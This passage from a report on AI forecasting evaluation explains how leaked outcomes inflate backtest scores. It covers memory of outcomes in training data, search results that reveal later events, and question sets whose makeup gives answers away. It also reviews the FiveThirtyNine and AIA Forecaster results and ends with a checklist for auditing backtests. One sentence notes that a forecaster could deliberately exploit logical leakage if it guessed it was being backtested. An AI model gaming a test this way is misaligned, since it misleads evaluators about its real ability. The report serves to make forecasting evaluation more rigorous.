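Zhang and Stadie use this idea to measure leakage. If accuracy without leakage changes smoothly over time and the model's memory stops at the cutoff, any jump in error exactly at the cutoff must come from leakage. The method needs a reliable cutoff date and enough questions close to it on both sides. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can miss some even there, because reports of the last outcomes before the cutoff may not have reached the training data.

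The alternative is to compare the model with a clean one, whose cutoff comes before all of the questions. Suppose the clean model scores 0.18 on the earlier questions and 0.21 on the later ones. That difference of 0.03 cannot come from leakage. If the model under test went from 0.14 to 0.21, a difference of 0.07, the extra 0.04 is the estimated leakage. Adding it back gives a corrected score of 0.18 for the earlier questions. The two models need not be equally accurate, but without leakage their accuracy must change over time in the same way. A clean model too weak to benefit from recency will make leakage look larger than it is. When the researchers compared Qwen3.5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-5, their leakage estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

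Even a faint memory can inflate a score considerably. Let *b* be the Brier score of the honest forecast and *w* the fraction of the distance from that forecast to the true outcome that leaked knowledge moves the model. The error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its former size, so the Brier score becomes (1 − *w*)²*b*. The gain is therefore

*b*(1 − (1 − *w*)²).

An honest forecast of 0.3 for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.7² = 0.49. If the model half remembers the answer, *w* is 0.5 and the forecast moves to 0.65. The score falls to 0.35² = 0.1225, an improvement of 0.3675. Perfect memory would improve the score by 0.49, so half remembering the answer gives 75% of the benefit. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, even perfect memory would improve the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most on questions with surprising outcomes, and the share of questions a model has seen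 is a poor guide to how much leakage improves its score. The formula assumes that leaked information always pulls the forecast towards the truth, but a misleading article would not.

### A test with planted answers

To test whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie created a known amount of leakage. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same general text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents for one copy included the outcomes, which the researchers removed from the documents for the other. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64.

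With no documents, the two copies performed about equally well. The copy with the answers had an advantage of about 0.01 in Brier score with one document, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. As the formula predicts, the advantage was concentrated on hard questions. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overestimated the advantage on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

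The boundary method found a jump of 0.052 at the planted cutoff for the copy with the answers, and no significant jump for the other copy. But the true average gain per question was only 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted answers were No, so the model began to lean towards No in general. This hurt it on later questions, where Yes was more common. A jump can therefore reveal a leak, but its size may not be the right amount to subtract from a score. The experiment used only one base model and added the answers after its main training, so leaks in ordinary training may behave differently.

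### What the audits of released models found

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage in a released forecaster, GPT-5.5. They asked it ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known and compared its forecasts with those in the public record from two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over the archived forecasts was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions that resolved in the 90 days after (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

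The result rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The same kind of analysis also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when nothing should have changed, though the whole interval for GPT-5.5 is above 0.048. When the comparison used models from other companies, the jump was smaller (0.034) and not significant. Those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have remembered some of the same answers, which would hide part of the leak. A leak in GPT-5.5 is the most likely explanation, but its size is uncertain.

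The other tests found no significant leakage. In the table, the boundary tests check for a jump at each model's own cutoff, and the matched tests use GPT-5 as the clean model. The last column gives the smallest leak that each test would detect 80% of the time.

| Model | Test | Estimated leakage | Smallest leak reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | boundary | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | boundary | 0.022 | 0.111 |
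| GPT-5.4 | boundary | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | boundary | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | matched | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | matched | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | matched | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | matched | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | matched | 0.000 | 0.046 |

The leaks these tests could miss are large. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best model on ForecastBench by 0.020, so a leak less than half the size of the smallest value in the last column could have erased their lead. The matched tests could also miss a leak in Qwen3.5. They compare questions from before and after July 2025, but Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. Its training data may include outcomes from both periods, and a leak of equal size in each would cancel out. The significantly negative estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 may also mean that subtracting GPT-5's change removes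 too much.

### Models trained only on old text

The most thorough solution is to train a model only on text written before the events it will forecast. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained models on only the text available at each point in time. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. A researcher can test the 2013 model on more than a decade of later events without worrying that it remembers them from training.

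These models are very small by current standards. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Qian and colleagues tested three families of dated models on the economic facts from their study, and accuracy was close to chance even for periods before the models' cutoffs. The models contained no information from after their cutoffs, but they had also retained little of the history that a forecaster would need.

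*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes using such models as a baseline for measuring leakage in ordinary models of similar size. They are much less useful for auditing a leading model because they are so weak. Like GPT-3.5 Turbo in the test of Qwen3.5, they would gain little from recent knowledge, so some of the leading model's legitimate knowledge would look like leakage.

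## Leaks through web search and the choice of questions

A model that remembers nothing about an outcome can still find it with a search engine, or work it out from the fact that the question is in the test. Search leaks became a public controversy in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024) that the bot beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. They called the bot superhuman because crowds are mostly better than any individual.

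### The FiveThirtyNine dispute

The bot used GPT-4o to write search queries, read the articles they returned, weigh reasons for and against the event, and estimate a probability. Phan and colleagues tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus. They relied on GPT-4o's stated training cutoff of October 2023 to prevent it from having learned the answers in training, and on a search engine's date filter to exclude articles that revealed them. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4), against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, gave Brier scores of 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd.

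The bot was ahead only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, and a correction called Platt scaling can move them further away. In its simplest form, it multiplies the log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by a constant. With a constant of 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81% and a forecast of 30% becomes 19%. Before this correction, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The correction improved its score by 0.0065, more than three times its final lead.

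The researchers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, though doing so might have improved them too. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters and declared a conflict of interest, raised this point in *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting* (2024). It suggested checking whether the bot would still win if both sides' forecasts were given the same correction.

Critics also doubted the cutoff. Danny Halawi, who had led the earlier study of forecasting with language models, pointed out that GPT-4o could report that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House of Representatives. This hardly contradicts an October cutoff, since Johnson was elected at the end of October 2023, but one of the questions in the Metaculus data was about his election. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.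 If it did, that is stronger evidence against an October cutoff, because nobody could have inferred an earthquake from earlier news.

The date filter was easier to check. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement's version on the forum LessWrong, took one of the researchers' own examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and searched Google for pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code also checked for tags showing when an article had last changed, but doubted that the tags were reliable.

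Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, and the crowd scored 0.141. These questions were harder for the crowd too, but the bot went from leading the crowd by 0.002 to trailing it by 0.054. Halawi posted the result informally, and one commenter wanted a second replication before trusting it. The result also doesn't show which fault had inflated the original score.

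Besides filtering articles by date, the researchers discarded those that obviously contained later information, as Paleka and colleagues note. One of the researchers said publicly that this screening was stricter than the critics assumed. Phan and colleagues had also explained that by "superhuman" they meant about as accurate as a crowd, not better than people in every respect, which is a much weaker claim than the title suggests. The original scores fit that weaker claim, but Halawi's do not. Metaculus offered to cover the bot's running costs if the team entered it in a live tournament, where none of these leaks could occur.

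### How search results reveal later events

The Iran article shows the simplest kind of search leak, in which a page's text changes but its date does not. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains many more examples of search leaks. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the date filter returned a missile database first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that contained no later information except in a list of related stories, which mentioned a launch in December 2023. Comments and adverts can reveal later events in the same way.

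Checking a page's date doesn't always prevent leaks. One page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. El Lahib and colleagues found a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran from 1951 to 2025 and listed no war. The absence of a war is enough to answer a question from 2021 about whether the two countries would be at war by 2024.

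The order of search results can also leak information, even if every page is unchanged and correctly dated. A search engine today ranks old pages using what has become important since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found an article near the top about how the Electoral College works. January 6 had no strong link to American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues cannot prove that later events caused these rankings, but they are the likely cause. A forecaster who sees an obscure laboratory ranked highly can guess that something will happen there.

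### How often date filters fail

El Lahib and colleagues measured the problem on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the date filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| a weak hint or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
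| major leakage or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Most forecasting systems read fewer than 100 pages per question, so they would encounter leaks less often than this. The model's ratings are also imperfect, matching human labels exactly on only 76% of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Pages for older questions contained later information more often, probably because they had had more time to change. Nearly half the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained it, compared with just over a quarter for questions from 2025.

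To see how much leaks improve a score, the researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that contained major leakage or the answer. Every question had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model did not have to find that page among dozens of clean ones, so leaks would probably improve scores less in an ordinary backtest.

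### Filters and stored pages

One way to reduce leaks is to have a second model read each search result and remove any that mention later events. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the models scored 41 to 45 without search and 56 to 61 with filtered search. With only a date filter, they scored 72 to 73, and each model gained 12.7 to 16.4 points over its score with the content filter. These gains are larger than the 11-point range between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test, so a ranking that mixes systems with different search filters could mean very little.

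The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the search results. It also removed some legitimate material, such as schedules of future events and speculation about them, so not all of the extra points came from leakage. Filtering can also make a model look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have been misleading before its update. A forecaster at the time would have had to deal with the misleading version, but the filter removes the article.

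Ma and colleagues checked 10,000 filtered results and still found facts from after the search cutoff in 137 of them (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that had passed the check. But the cutoff was the day before each question's recorded resolution, and for one question, about a race in Monaco, a report of the result had already appeared by then. A filter that looks for facts from after the cutoff cannot catch such a report.

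Another fix is to store copies of web pages before the outcome is known, so that later edits cannot reveal it. FutureSearch has built such a system. According to El Lahib and colleagues, Google still ranks the results, but the forecaster receives only pages stored before the question resolved. Someone has to collect these pages in advance, and they cover less than the open web. Ma and colleagues add that each new set of questions for newer models needs a new collection of pages.

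Using stored pages does not stop leaks through the search ranking, as FutureSearch acknowledges. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by the words they share with the query, or using a search model trained before the forecast date. Both would probably find pages that are less useful. An easier compromise is to search only Wikipedia and news sites with reliable dates, but this also gives the forecaster less information.

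### When the choice of questions gives the answer away

A backtest can leak answers even without web search. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether some event will happen before 2036. If the event had not happened, the question would still be open and not in the set, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. The leaked answer can also be no. If a tester in 2025 used a resolved question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

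They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' set had resolved early in this way, including one about a civil war in Sudan before 2036. In another dataset, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. If a forecaster would normally score 0.20 on these questions but gets them exactly right, a share of 10% improves its average score by 0.02, which is more than ten times FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd.

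A forecaster can exploit the leak deliberately only if it knows or guesses that it is in a backtest. But developers who tune a system on such a set of questions could unknowingly teach it to favour yes.

Testers can fix this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test. The question about whether Starship would launch before 1 May 2023 resolved as Yes on 20 April. A tester collecting resolved questions on 25 April would have to exclude it, because it could not yet have resolved as No. By May, it could have resolved either way, so the tester could include it. This rule reduces the number of usable questions, which are already scarce, and removes most long-range ones.

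Questions written after the event have a different bias, because researchers often generate them from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One dataset included the question of whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers were over 80% accurate on the dataset's yes-or-no questions.

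Companies that close also drop out of the news. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about a company's revenue in late 2025. If the company shut down in early 2025, a question generator working from later news would probably never produce that question, so the test would include too few unexpected closures.

The dataset's creators had tried to balance it by altering questions to reverse their answers. Paleka and colleagues still judged over 90% of the questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit this judgment is subjective. Questions that people wrote before the event avoid the problem, but there are fewer of them, and they reflect what users of forecasting sites find interesting.

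### The AIA Forecaster

A more careful claim of human-level forecasting came from the investment firm Bridgewater. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, described a system that makes ten independent forecasts, each with its own web searches. A supervising model then looks for disagreements and searches again to settle them, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. On the ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters, a difference too small to be statistically significant. (The superforecasters' score is higher than the 0.096 in ForecastBench's own results, apparently because here each question counts equally and most are dataset questions.)

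This was a backtest, so Alur and colleagues looked for leaks. A language model flagged suspicious search results, and people checked 502 of its decisions. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of results contained later information. The true rate may be a little higher, since people found leaks in 9 (2.1%) of the 421 unflagged results they checked.

Even a low leak rate per search result can affect many questions. If a system reads 50 results for a question and leaks are independent, a rate of 1.65% gives it a 56% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would reduce the number affected. The researchers therefore measured the effect on the score, using a version of the system without the supervisor or recalibration. Removing every flagged response changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had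 five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. These changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034, but neither test can account for leaks that the flagging model missed or for memory in the forecasting model's weights.

Alur and colleagues also addressed the main statistical objection to FiveThirtyNine. Before recalibration, their system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. They took their scaling constant (√3, about 1.73) from earlier research instead of fitting it to the test, and they applied the same correction to the superforecasters' forecasts. The recalibrated system was ahead even with the constant that gave the superforecasters their best score.

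The system did less well against heavily traded prediction markets. On 322 such markets, with forecasts at five dates each, it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, so the system added some information. The researchers chose these markets by resolution date, which may have included some of the early resolutions that cause logical leakage.

They also ran a live test in August 2025, without letting the system see market prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. Markets that close early can include some with distant deadlines whose events have already happened, which helps a forecaster that leans towards yes. The test compared the system with market prices rather than with superforecasters, so it cannot confirm that the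 system matches superforecasters. That claim depends on the backtest and on the same 2024 human forecasts that Good Judgment criticised as a baseline for the live ranking.

*AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept any of these backtests as conclusive evidence that a bot forecasts as well as a superforecaster, and calls for live tests. That is reasonable, but the AIA result deserves much more weight than FiveThirtyNine's, because the AIA paper measured the leaks it found and showed that removing them hardly changed the score.

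### A checklist for published backtests

1. Check that every question resolved after the release date of every model in the system.
2. Check that each question's deadline had passed when the researchers collected the set. If some deadlines were still ahead, look for a score without those questions.
3. Find out who wrote the questions and when. Be wary of questions that someone generated from news after the event.
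4. See how the researchers restricted search. A date filter alone is not enough, so look for stored pages or a filter that reads the content.
5. Look for a leak count that people have verified, and for a score that excludes the affected questions. A low rate per page can still mean a high rate per question.
6. Compare the model with people either before recalibration or after the same recalibration of both. Check whether the model could see the crowd forecast.
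7. Compare the model's lead with its margin of error and with the leakage that the audit could have missed.
8. Look for a live test of the same system against the same human or market benchmark, with enough resolved questions to detect a difference of the size claimed.
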